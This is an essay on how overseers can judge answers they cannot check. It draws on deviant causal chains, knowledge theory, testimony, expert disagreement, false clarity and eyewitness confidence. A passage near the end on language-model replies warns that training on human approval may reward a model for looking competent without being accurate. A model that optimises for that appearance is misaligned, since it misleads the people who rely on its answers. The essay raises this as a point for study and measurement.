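Philosophers of action have a similar problem. Donald Davidson held that when someone acts for a reason, her beliefs and desires cause what she does. In 1973 he described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused what he wanted, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

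The climber is now the standard example of a deviant causal chain, though it wasn't the first. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* also cites Roderick Chisholm's 1966 case, in which a reckless driver runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle he wanted to kill. Keil notes that theories of knowledge and perception face the same difficulty.

In the lava case a belief matches a fact, and in the climbing case an event matches a wish. Both matches look like the result of the usual process but are due to luck. However, the climber's wish did cause the fall, whereas the eruption played no part in causing the finder's belief. Strictly speaking, then, the causal chain in the lava case is missing rather than deviant, so the newspaper reader is a closer parallel to the climber.

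Davidson despaired of spelling out the "right way" for a reason to cause an action. Keil defends this pessimism, arguing that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares deviance to a medicine's side effects, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. An overseer is somewhat better off than a philosopher of action because, even if she can't define the right way for knowledge to produce detail, she can usually say which way she is assuming. She might assume, for example, that the author wrote down the steps that led to the answer, and whether the author did so is an ordinary factual question.

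### Three places where a verdict can go astray

Philosophers also sort deviant chains by where they go wrong. The climber's nerves interfere before he has done anything. Keil contrasts him with a gunman, invented by Daniel Bennett, who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired on purpose, and the chain went wrong only after that. A verdict on an answer can go wrong in three places.

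The problem may be in the link between an answer's correctness and its surface feature. The bored contractor's answer is right, but most of its length is padding, which can also raise a reward model's score. The planted lava is another example, because the verdict is true but someone put the lava back by hand.

The link between the feature and the verdict may fail when the overseer responds to something that accompanies the feature instead of the feature itself. Suppose a firm's software adds a cover page with a logo to every reply longer than a page. A manager may think she is responding to the detail when she is responding to the logo. The detail may be genuine and her verdict true, but she would also have approved two pages of nonsense with the same cover.

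Or it may lie between the overseer's reasons and her reliance on the feature. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. *Basing as Conjuring* (2015) extends the term to intentions, actions and judgements, so it covers the climber too. This link fails if the office manager has years of records that support trusting detailed replies but trusts this one because it makes her feel looked after. She could also repeat the climber's accident if the thought that the reply is probably right, and that she can finally go home, excites her so much that her hand jerks and clicks "approve".

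These failures need different checks. Finding padding requires asking how the author came to write so much. Showing the manager the same text without the cover page can reveal whether the logo mattered. Her reasons are harder to test, because the records and the pleasant feeling favour the same replies. But a colleague might show her that the records were wrong and that detailed replies have failed as often as short ones. If she still approves detailed replies, the records were probably never her reason.

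### Sensitivity

Philosophers have proposed several ways of telling a good chain from a lucky one. Sensitivity, which Enoch, Spectre and Fisher applied to the blue bus, was part of the definition of knowledge that Robert Nozick published in 1981. As Barrington (2020) explains in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, the belief must be true and sensitive, and the person must be such that they would still have held it in slightly different circumstances where it was still true. The belief of the man who found the planted lava isn't sensitive. If the mountain had never erupted, the hoaxer would still have put his lava there, and the finder would still have believed there had been an eruption.

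Nozick had to add that the person's method of forming the belief stays the same. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows he is well, because if he had been ill and she had seen him, she would have noticed.

Even with this addition, a belief can meet the conditions without being knowledge. Barrington imagines a president who has governed well for twenty years and then loses his memory. In hospital he reads an accurate article about what a good president he was, and he believes it because it flatters him. If the article had been inaccurate, it would most likely have called him a bad president, and he wouldn't have believed it. His belief is sensitive, but he doesn't know that the article is accurate. An overseer who approves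 whatever flatters her could be sensitive in the same way.

A belief can also be knowledge without being sensitive. In another of Barrington's cases, an official authorises a nuclear bomb that wipes out a whole country, and concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could survive this blast by standing on his head in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. If Frank had survived, he would probably have done it this way, since sparing one man changes the world less than cancelling the bomb. The official would still have thought Frank was dead, so his belief is insensitive, but it would be very odd to deny that he knows Frank is dead.

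### Differential explanation

Christopher Peacocke suggested a different test in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). A cause *differentially explains* an effect when the effect is a function of the cause, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a function of the temperature. If the cause had been a little different, the effect would have differed to match. The climber's case fails this test because if he had wanted only to lower the other man by a metre, his nervousness would have loosened his grip just as much.

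Applied to evidence, the idea requires a sign to vary with the thing it signifies. The original lava meets this requirement because a larger eruption would have left more lava over a wider area. The hoaxer would have laid the same lava after a large eruption, a small one or none, so the planted lava doesn't meet it.

Peacocke saw that intentional action takes more than movements that vary with a person's intentions. A neurophysiologist might read a man's intentions from his brain and then stimulate his muscles so that his body carries them out exactly, but the man wouldn't be acting. To rule out such cases, Peacocke excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions.

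That remedy is too strict for evidence. Suppose the person who removed the lava was a conservator who photographed every piece and later put each one back where it had lain. The lava's position now depends on the eruption as well as her intentions, and the finder seems to know about the eruption much as a museum visitor can know the shape of a vase from its reassembled fragments. The problem in Goldman's case is therefore that the person who placed the lava knew nothing of the eruption, not that he placed it by hand. Similarly, an editor can expand a contractor's notes into four clear paragraphs without making the detail worthless as evidence, provided the detail still depends on what the contractor knew.

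Without the remedy, though, the test counts some cases as knowledge that aren't. Barrington describes a student who asks his roommate to stamp on the floor above the exam room if it starts to hail, so that he can move his car. During the exam he hears pounding, takes it for the signal and concludes that it is hailing. He is right, but there is no room above, and the pounding is the hail hitting the roof. Barrington uses the case against Nozick, and it works equally well against Peacocke's test. The noise varies very closely with the hail, but the student doesn't know that it is hailing, because he is wrong about what he is hearing.

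### Basing

Differential explanation concerns a sign's history. It can't show whether a judge relied on the sign for a good reason, which was the president's problem. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, tries to define such reliance by imagining experiments on a person's mind. An *intervention* changes one factor and affects anything else only through that factor. In his account, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason is a direct and actual cause of the belief.

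McCain explains the two kinds of cause with a fire. An arsonist plants an incendiary device, which fails, but a short circuit produces a spark that starts a fire. The device is a *direct cause* because, under some arrangement of the other factors (oxygen in the room, but no short circuit and no spark), whether it worked would determine whether a fire broke out. It isn't an *actual cause*, because in the actual circumstances the fire would have started whether or not the device worked. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, since it can affect the fire only through the spark.

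The office manager's records can be like the failed device. They could have led her to trust the detailed reply, but if her trust comes from the feeling of being looked after, changing the records would make no difference. McCain also requires that the reasons be strong enough to sustain the belief alone if an experimenter switched off all its other direct causes. A manager who would stop trusting the reply without the pleasant feeling fails that condition, even if the records had some influence on her.

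The requirement of direct causation is supposed to exclude accidents like the climber's. *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, Syndicate's introduction to a symposium on McCain's later book, explains that the evidence must not cause the belief through mental states that are irrelevant as evidence, such as excitement at the thought of going home.

Flowerree's *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* offers a counterexample. Chet, an employer, correctly judges that an applicant called Trayvon has a weak file. It shows little experience and no prestigious school, and these facts cause Chet's verdict. But Chet doesn't realise that he would have judged the same file differently if the name had sounded white. His bias affects how he interprets his reasons but isn't one of them, so on Flowerree's view his belief meets all McCain's conditions without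 being justified. An overseer might likewise read four paragraphs from one contractor as thoroughness and the same four paragraphs from another as waffle. Her reasons would look good in any single case, and only a comparison across contractors would reveal her bias.

Flowerree also argues that evidence never causes a belief directly. It makes the claim seem true, and the seeming then produces the belief, just as the short circuit works through the spark. If the seeming stays fixed, changing the evidence has no effect on the belief. No belief would then rest on evidence, which can't be right. McCain could try leaving the seeming off the list of relevant factors, since he lets the purpose of an inquiry determine the list. But he also says that when the inquiry is about basing, the list should consist mainly of mental states, and a seeming is a mental state.

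### Justified without knowing

The man who found the planted lava lacks knowledge, but he isn't unreasonable. Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* outlines *process reliabilism*, the theory of justification Goldman proposed about ten years after the lava paper. It holds that a belief is justified if a highly reliable psychological process produced it. People who infer eruptions from lava are nearly always right, so the finder used a good method and was justified, even though his belief was true by luck on this occasion. Harman similarly says of Gettier's cases in general that a person may be equally justified in two situations and have knowledge in only one.

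The office manager can defend her trust in the bored contractor in the same way. If her method usually works, one deviant reply doesn't make it a bad method. But this defence requires her method to be reliable, and few people would call the invented table's 75 per cent reliable, or even the 86 per cent for choosing between a detailed reply and a bare one.

It is also unclear which method she is using. It could be described as trusting detailed replies, trusting detailed replies from database specialists or, if the specialist charges by the word, trusting detailed replies from people with a reason to pad them. These descriptions all fit the same verdict, but each may have a different success rate. Barrington thinks that when we judge whether a belief is justified, we define the method more broadly than Nozick's conditions do and consider how well it works for people generally. That explains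 why the president's belief isn't justified. Believing what flatters you happens to work for him when the subject is his presidency, but it is a poor method for anyone else. For practical purposes, an overseer should use the most specific description for which she has some idea of the success rate.

Some philosophers would require more than reliability. Barrington describes a patient who insists on a medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is excellent. The patient has the disease, tests positive, and believes the result. Barrington denies that the patient knows he has the disease, but concedes that a philosopher who gives no weight to the patient's own evidence may not be persuaded. The patient is much like someone who suspects measles from Koplik spots without any reason to connect the two.

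### Two replies of the same length

A customer asks a support company whether a 2,000-gigabyte disk will hold a year's backups. He keeps thirty nightly copies and twelve monthly ones. Each copy takes up 40 gigabytes now, and he expects the database to grow by 10 per cent over the year.

Ruth, one of the technicians, replies in 120 words. She explains that there will be 42 copies, none larger than 44 gigabytes, so they need at most 1,848 gigabytes and will fit with about 150 to spare. Her colleague Colin does the same sum in his head and writes "Yes, it will fit". He then restates this five times, because his previous employer sent back any reply shorter than 120 words and he still writes to that length.

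Their supervisor has 200 replies to approve every day. About 120 are long, and 114 of those are correct. The other 80 are short, and only 46 are correct. She therefore reads the short replies carefully and approves the long ones unread, assuming they are long because their authors worked the problem through. She approves both Ruth's reply and Colin's.

| Test | Ruth: necessary steps | Colin: repetition |
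|---|---|---|
| Is the supervisor right about why the reply is long? | Yes | No |
| If the disk had been too small, would she have stopped believing that it was big enough? | Yes | Yes |
| If the reply had been wrong, would she have stopped believing that it was correct? | No | No |
| Does the length vary with the working? | Yes | No |
| Does her verdict rest on her reasons? | Yes | Yes |
| Does her method usually give the right verdict? | Yes | Yes |

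By Goldman's standard, the supervisor knows that Ruth's reply is correct but not that Colin's is. Colin's case is like the misprinted newspaper. An unbroken causal chain runs from the size of the disk through his mental arithmetic to his "yes". But the supervisor trusts the "yes" because she thinks his working made the reply long, when in fact his habit did.

Sensitivity doesn't distinguish Ruth's reply from Colin's. If the disk had been too small, either of them would have said so at the same length and the supervisor would have believed it, so her belief about the disk is sensitive in both cases. If either had made an arithmetic mistake, the reply would have been just as long and she would still have approved it, so her belief that the reply is correct is not sensitive in either case.

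Differential explanation does separate Ruth's reply from Colin's. If the customer had asked about three disks of different sizes, Ruth would have needed more steps and words, while Colin would still have stopped at about 120 words. But as with the student's 31 digits, the length of Ruth's reply varies with her working rather than with whether the reply is correct.

McCain's account gives the same result for both replies because it depends only on what goes on in the supervisor's mind, which was the same each time. It would distinguish her from another supervisor who approved the same replies because he liked the look of a full page.

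The supervisor's method is right for 95 per cent of long replies, so a reliabilist would say she was justified in approving Colin's reply as well as Ruth's. But her justification depends on most of her technicians not writing like Colin. Suppose the company adopts his old employer's rule and sends back every reply under 120 words. The technicians know no more than before, so 160 of the 200 replies are still correct, but now all 200 are long. If she keeps approving long replies unread, she will approve 40 wrong ones a day instead of 6. She will also no longer be justified in approving Ruth's reply because of its length, even though Ruth would have written the same 120 words without the rule.

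## Two experts and a listener who cannot follow them

Ruth's supervisor could have checked the disk arithmetic herself in a minute, but a juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell down couldn't check their calculations even in a month. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks whether someone in the juror's position can ever be justified in believing one expert rather than the other.

The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a well-known American judge, asked how a jury can decide between two experts when courts call experts because juries are incompetent to decide such matters (quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, but Goldman thinks laypeople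 can sometimes do better.

He calls this the *novice/2-expert problem*. Scientists can assess each other more easily, because they can compare a colleague's claims with their own opinions about the subject. A novice has no opinions about it, or none she trusts enough to use.

### What the listener can follow

Suppose the office manager gets her two contractors on a call to argue about the backups. She can check some of what they say. If the second contractor mentions that staff enter orders until midnight, she can look at the rota. Goldman calls such statements *exoteric*. *Esoteric* statements belong to the experts' field, and the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. The manager doesn't understand the words in some of them, such as a remark about write-ahead logs. She understands others, such as the claim that the files copied first can disagree with the files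 copied last, but has no idea whether they are true.

An argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion in two ways. In *direct argumentative justification*, she becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. The manager will rarely have this kind of justification. Many of the premises are esoteric, the contractors disagree about how much they prove, and she doesn't know what else might undermine them.

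In *indirect argumentative justification*, the listener considers how well each expert argued. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal whenever her opponent presents evidence, while he never rebuts hers. On the call, the first contractor might say he has backed up databases by copying the folder for ten years. The second asks how many of those copies he has ever restored, since a bad copy looks just like a good one until someone needs it. He says that the copying always finishes without an error message. She answers that the copying program reports files it couldn't read, but can't detect whether the files agree with one another. When she brings up the orders that staff enter during the copy, he repeats that the folder holds everything. She adds that the database comes with its own backup tool, which its makers probably wouldn't have written if copying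 the folder were enough, and he starts talking about his prices instead.

The manager can't tell whether the second contractor's rebuttals are correct or her evidence is as strong as it sounds, but she can tell that the second contractor had an answer to everything and the first had none. Goldman thinks the manager may reasonably take this *dialectical superiority* as an inconclusive sign that the second contractor has more information about the question or a better method of using it. Hardwig overlooked that the manager can have a reason of her own to think the second contractor's reasons are better than the first's, even though she doesn't have those reasons herself.

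### Two inferences

The manager needs two inferences to reach a verdict from the call. She first infers from the way the contractors argued that the second has more expertise. Goldman calls this an inference to the best explanation, because the manager accepts the hypothesis that best explains what she heard. She then infers from this greater expertise that the second contractor's answer is more likely to be true.

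Some uncertainty enters at each step. Suppose that exactly one contractor is right. Let $a$ be the probability that whoever argues better has more expertise, and $b$ the probability that whoever has more expertise is right. If arguing well is connected with being right only through expertise, the probability that the better arguer is right is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

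With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$, this comes to 0.62. The manager does only somewhat better than she would by tossing a coin, even though both inferences are fairly good. If either number is one half, the result is one half, however high the other is.

The first inference fails when something other than expertise explains the one-sided debate. The first contractor may be shy, or may think the objections too silly to answer. Or the second contractor's rebuttals may be confident nonsense, and the manager can tell that a reply was given but not whether it was any good. Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, doubts for this reason that dialectical superiority has any substantial weight. A quack may raise objections and answer questions as well as a competent expert, or better. The listener could count only good objections and correct answers, but she would already have to be an expert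 to recognize them.

In a debate, though, the quack has an opponent who knows the subject and wants to expose him, and the listener can follow some of what the opponent brings out. If the second contractor gets the first to admit that he has never restored a backup, the manager can see without any training that this matters. So Grundmann's objection is stronger against a written answer that nobody has challenged than against a debate.

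People who argue badly can also be right. Grundmann mentions the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them. He might well have lost a debate to a less able mathematician who was better read. Grundmann also imagines a man called Max, who can't do complex mathematics but gets the answer to any mathematical question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, and Max couldn't rebut objections by himself, but asking him would still be a good way to get the right answer.

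The second inference, from expertise to truth, looks safer because Goldman defines expertise partly in terms of truth. In his main sense of the word, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skills to find true answers to new questions in it. But this definition makes the first inference harder. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether folder copies restore properly, from secondary questions about the evidence and arguments people have offered. He allows a weaker sense of "expert" that includes someone who has mastered the secondary questions but is largely wrong about the primary ones. Debates mostly reveal expertise in this weaker sense. For example, a learned phrenologist might have had a reply to every objection to reading character from the shape of the skull.

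Some philosophers doubt that recognised experts give better answers than novices. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites studies in which experts' forecasts, diagnoses and decisions were often no better than those of novices, and sometimes no better than chance. He adds that experts share many of the novices' biases. Experienced programmers, for example, are as prone as beginners to test software with data that support what they already believe about it. He argues that we should not trust an expert who is right 55 per cent of the time, just as nobody would trust a watch that was.

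One reply is that being right 55 per cent of the time can be poor or excellent, depending on how many answers are possible. Goldman observes that a patient who consults a doctor is in effect asking which of tens of thousands of medicines will help. A doctor who chose correctly 55 per cent of the time would do far better than someone guessing. The manager's question has only two possible answers, so Mizrahi's comparison is fair in her case. If contractors with more expertise were right about backups only 55 per cent of the time, then even a debate that showed her for certain which contractor was the better expert would give her no more than a 55 per cent chance of getting the right answer.

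### Polish and the market for it

Goldman mentions quickness and smoothness as further signs of expertise, but considers them far more tenuous. An expert who answers an objection at once and without stumbling may have met it before and worked out a reply. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without the knowledge. In a footnote, he credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with the point that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. The footnote's examples are ancient Greece, where sophists taught rhetoric for money, and legal systems in which each side presents its own experts.

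When lawyers can pay coaches to make expert witnesses speak smoothly, smoothness becomes weaker evidence that a witness is well informed. Suppose that, without coaching, 60 per cent of well-informed witnesses and 30 per cent of badly informed ones speak smoothly, a likelihood ratio of 2. If coaches then train all the others and succeed with half of them, 80 per cent of well-informed witnesses and 65 per cent of badly informed ones will speak smoothly, and the ratio will fall to about 1.2. In a real market it could fall further, because a lawyer whose expert has a weak case has more to gain from hiring a coach.

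Coaching an expert witness to speak fluently isn't always deceptive. A chemist who knows her subject but mumbles may need a coach to help her explain it. But coaching can also help a witness hide what he doesn't know, so the jury can't tell from fluency alone whether a witness knows the subject.

Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, is more pessimistic than Goldman about laypeople in general. He imagines that two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that a dozen non-mathematicians settle the matter after listening to both groups. He finds the way American courts treat scientific evidence disturbingly similar. Judges and juries who don't understand the aims and methods of science choose between scientists by their credentials, reputation and demeanour, and Brewer calls the resulting judgments "epistemically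 arbitrary". He argues that verdicts based on them are often legally unjustified too.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong for a choice based on weak evidence. A juror who favours the smoother witness at a ratio of 1.2 will be right slightly more often than one who tosses a coin. But Brewer is writing about courts, and the blue bus case suggests that a court needs more than slightly favourable odds before it orders someone to pay damages.

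Readers have even less evidence than listeners. A reader usually can't tell whether a paragraph took two minutes or a week to write, so she can't use speed as evidence. She can see whether the writing is smooth, but an author can revise a paragraph until it is, which a witness under cross-examination can't do with an answer.

### Other experts, interests and track records

Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: agreement among experts, appraisals of an expert by other experts (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

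Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts influence each other. In one of Goldman's examples, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. Write $X(H)$ for "expert X believes hypothesis $H$". Someone who already knows that X believes $H$ gains more evidence for it from Y's agreement only if

$$P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \,\&\, H) > P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \,\&\, \neg H).$$

Y's agreement with X is further evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A follower agrees with his guru in either case, so both probabilities are 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if he agrees 40 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong.

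Someone who has only the text of one answer can't check how many experts agree with it. If the author writes that most administrators agree with her, the reader has only her word for it. With several answers to the same question, a reader can count how many agree, but also needs some reason to think that their authors didn't all get their opinion from the same place.

Goldman argues that credentials also reflect agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. In an unsigned text, credentials are either missing or impossible to check.

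Interests are sometimes visible in the text, as when a reply that recommends a backup service ends with an offer to sell one. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows that a drug company paid for a report therefore has reason to treat a favourable conclusion more cautiously, although the gap doesn't prove that money distorted the conclusions, since companies may pay mainly for research on drugs that already look promising.

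Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence of all. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a driver who can't mend her car can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. If someone keeps being right about such things in advance, the novice can infer that he knows something she doesn't. She can then extend some trust to the people he has trained.

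Grundmann objects that this method has narrow limits. Historians and philosophers make few predictions, and many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople can't interpret the results. He recommends trusting science, when it is working properly, to select people with at least minimal expertise, then following their consensus. This is sensible advice about climate change but won't help the manager much, because no scientific community has selected either of her contractors. She would do better to ask the first contractor to restore last night's copy while she watches. A failed restore would settle the question, but a single success would prove little if last night was quiet.

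An overseer who reads many answers and later learns which were right can build a track record for each author, or even for a feature, which someone who sees only one anonymous text can't do. Real frequencies like those in the invented table would have to come from such a record.

### Taking someone's word

Goldman doesn't try to settle why anyone is entitled to believe what others say. Philosophers of testimony disagree about that, and style plays different roles in their theories.

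*Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs ordinary evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere. The opposing thesis is that a hearer may assume without evidence that any speaker is trustworthy, unless there are special circumstances. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* rejects this as a licence to be gullible. She thinks the hearer must assess the particular speaker on the particular topic, partly by watching for signs that the speaker can't be trusted, but needn't prove that people in general are reliable. For a reader who doesn't know the author, detail and hedging may be most of the evidence there is.

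Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers for trustworthiness form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. Many philosophers have assumed otherwise. *Deception detection research* quotes Jennifer Lackey's claim that ordinary adults have ample evidence that nervousness and a lack of eye contact are signs of an unreliable speaker. But research on catching liars doesn't measure how well people spot honest mistakes. The first contractor sincerely believes that copying the folder is enough, so there is no lie for the manager to detect.

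On the other side, Tyler Burge and C. A. J. Coady think that hearers are entitled by default to believe what people tell them. Burge holds that a person may accept anything intelligible presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. This view is attractive because people check very little for themselves. As Coady points out in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, most of us haven't confirmed the geography of the world or made the observations that show how far away the stars are. So it seems that nobody has enough evidence of her own to infer that testimony is reliable. Goldman isn't sure. A small child who hears people talk about the cat can see that they are looking at it, so she may collect a good deal of evidence early on that people talk about what they know.

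If the manager had received only one reply, she would be entitled to believe it by default. Its style could only remove that entitlement, for instance if the reply contradicted itself. In Goldman's spoken example, a man sitting in his parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describing the passing cars. He is entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

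When two replies conflict, however, the default entitlement can't help the manager choose between them. She may have been entitled to believe either reply alone, but she can't be entitled to believe both. If she uses detail to choose, she needs evidence that detail is a good way to choose. Burge's followers would then have to ask her for much the same evidence as Fricker does.

In *Getting told and being believed*, Moran (2005) takes a third position, that a speaker who tells someone something offers a reason to believe it that is essentially different from ordinary evidence. A man's yellow skin is evidence of jaundice whether or not he wants anyone to notice it. When a contractor tells the manager that a copy may fail, the contractor freely gives an assurance that this is so, and a manager who accepts it believes the contractor as well as the statement. *Telling As Inviting To Trust* similarly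 distinguishes two ways of entitling someone to a belief. A speaker can influence the hearer's evidence, perhaps by asserting something in the hearer's presence, and then the hearer remains responsible for what she concludes from it. Or the speaker can invite the hearer to trust her.

On this view, a manager who believes a reply because it is long is treating its length as a symptom, as a doctor treats yellow skin. The length may be good evidence, but the manager isn't taking the author's word, since a contractor doesn't vouch for her answer by making it four paragraphs long. A hedge does change what its author vouches for. Because the second contractor wrote "may well fail" instead of "will fail", she hasn't misled anyone if tonight's copy restores without trouble. The manager can also treat the hedge as a sign of care. If a writer hedges everywhere out of habit, her hedges still limit what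 she vouches for, but they are no longer evidence of care.

Moran's view also has to explain why an assurance should give anyone a reason to believe, when people lie and vouch for things they have no authority to vouch for. In *The presumption of assurance*, Faulkner (2021) answers that the reason comes from the trust hearers place in what speakers tell them. That may explain how testimony works between two people. But the manager has assurances from two contractors and can't trust both, so she still has to look for evidence about which of them deserves her trust.

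### Clarity made to order

A surface feature can make a wrong answer look right. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen describes one that can also stop people from looking any further. He calls it "clarity", the feeling that goes with understanding something. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people use confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal that they have thought enough.

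The simplest part of this feeling is ease. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen reports an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises. However, anyone can also make a false statement more believable by printing it in a legible font.

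A more ambitious manipulator gives people the feeling of understanding. People who understand a subject can see how its parts connect, sort new cases into categories and produce explanations quickly. Nguyen argues that someone can design a system of ideas to give people all these experiences without the understanding. Conspiracy theories do this by explaining every disagreement as the work of the same hidden enemy. Nguyen quotes a flat-earth film-maker who says the universe now feels "more manageable". The designer has an advantage over an honest teacher because his ideas don't have to fit the facts and only have to seem right until his audience stops checking.

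The first contractor could easily have made the manager feel that she understood backups. He might have told her that a database folder is like a filing cabinet, and that photocopying every sheet gives you a copy of everything in it. This is much easier to grasp than the second contractor's four paragraphs. It is also wrong, because a database can change while it is being copied. The flaw is easy to miss because nobody imagines clerks rewriting the sheets while the photocopier is running. A manager who accepted the comparison wouldn't have asked about orders entered at night.

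Teachers who understand their subject often explain it clearly, and some answers that sound confused really are, so an overseer can't ignore clarity altogether. Nguyen doesn't think people who fall for false clarity are simply lazy or gullible, and argues in a later paper that limited beings in a vast world have to use shortcuts and trust each other, so they can't make themselves invulnerable.

People can correct a shortcut if their mistakes become obvious. Nguyen points out that engineers with a bad theory of bridges will find out when the bridges collapse, whereas someone with a bad moral theory may never find out. Backups are in between, because a wrong answer about them does eventually become obvious, but possibly not until the firm loses its orders. The manager should therefore be more suspicious of the filing cabinet explanation than of an equally neat explanation of why the printer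 has jammed, which she can test in a minute.

### When a language model writes the reply

A language model could have written either contractor's reply, and it isn't clear that such a reply would be testimony. On Moran's account, the manager would need someone who freely gave her an assurance. The company that sells the model might give one, but many companies warn customers that their models make mistakes. Without a speaker who vouches for it, the reply is more like an instrument reading. Burge's principle is harder to apply because it covers whatever someone presents as true, and it is debatable whether a model presents anything as true or only produces the kind of sentence people use to do that. The reductionists' requirement of competence still makes sense for a model, but it is hard to say what sincerity would be.

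The manager trusted detail because of her experience with people. Contractors who know a subject can usually say more about it, and busy contractors don't write four paragraphs unless they think the matter deserves it. She can't assume that either holds for a model, which can produce four paragraphs about anything in seconds. If she treats the reply as an instrument reading, its detail is evidence only if this model's detailed answers are right more often than its brief ones, which someone has to measure.

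That is easier to do for a model than for a contractor. A tester can put thousands of questions with known answers to a model in an afternoon, which gives her the kind of track record that Goldman thought a juror could hardly ever obtain. She should choose questions like those users will ask, since a record on school chemistry may not carry over to questions about backups. If the developer then trains the model further on people's approval, she would have to measure again, because the training may directly reward looking competent, much as Brewer's market for demeanour does.

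## The eyewitness who says how sure she is

Since the 1970s, psychologists have been measuring how often eyewitnesses are right at each level of confidence. They stage a crime or show a film of one, then ask people to pick the culprit from a set of photographs and say how sure they are.

Jurors see a witness only at trial. In 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her. The jury convicted him largely on her testimony, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells (2017) report in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that when she first saw his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her choice, and she became more and more certain. Her early hedge was a good guide to how far to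 trust her identification, unlike her later certainty.

### Where the confidence comes from

When a witness looks at a row of faces, each one matches her memory of the culprit to some degree. Usually only the culprit's face matches strongly, because his face produced the memory. The strong match makes her pick him and feel sure, so her confidence is evidence that she picked correctly, even though it didn't cause her to do so.

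Wixted and Wells explain this with signal detection theory, a standard model of recognition. It gives each face a memory strength. Culprits tend to have higher strengths than innocent people, but the two ranges overlap. The witness identifies a face if its strength passes a threshold, and expresses more confidence if it passes a higher one. In an example they use to illustrate the model, witnesses see 100 guilty suspects and 100 innocent ones:

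| Witness's confidence | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 2 | 18.5 |
| Medium | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Low | 13 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Any level | 63 | 15 | 4.2 |

Of the 39 confident identifications, 95 per cent are correct, compared with 59 per cent of the 22 hesitant ones. A witness's confidence is evidence of accuracy only while the strength of the match is her sole reason for feeling sure. If she sees the suspect's face again at a hearing, it will feel more familiar at the trial, and she may not realise that the hearing is the reason.

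### A weak correlation and a strong relationship

For a long time psychologists told courts that an eyewitness's confidence was nearly worthless as evidence of accuracy. The early studies scored each decision as right or wrong and correlated the scores with confidence, and the correlations mostly fell between 0 and 0.2. In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and three colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who had picked someone from a lineup. Although that is a respectable correlation, later authors kept citing the paper as proof that the relationship was weak. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

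A juror wants to know how often witnesses as sure as this one are right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't measure that, because it depends on how widely the witnesses' confidence varies. Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that it can be low even if witnesses are perfectly calibrated. For example, if half the witnesses say they are 60 per cent sure and half say 80 per cent, and both groups are right exactly that often, the correlation is only 0.22. If the two groups say 10 and 90 per cent, and are again right that often, it is 0.8.

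Accuracy at each level of confidence is a better guide to whether a witness is right than the overall correlation between confidence and accuracy. In a 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Gary Wells, witnesses who picked someone were right 27 per cent of the time if their confidence was 20 per cent or lower, and 85 per cent of the time if it was 90 per cent or higher. The correlations in the same experiment were only 0.32 and 0.36.

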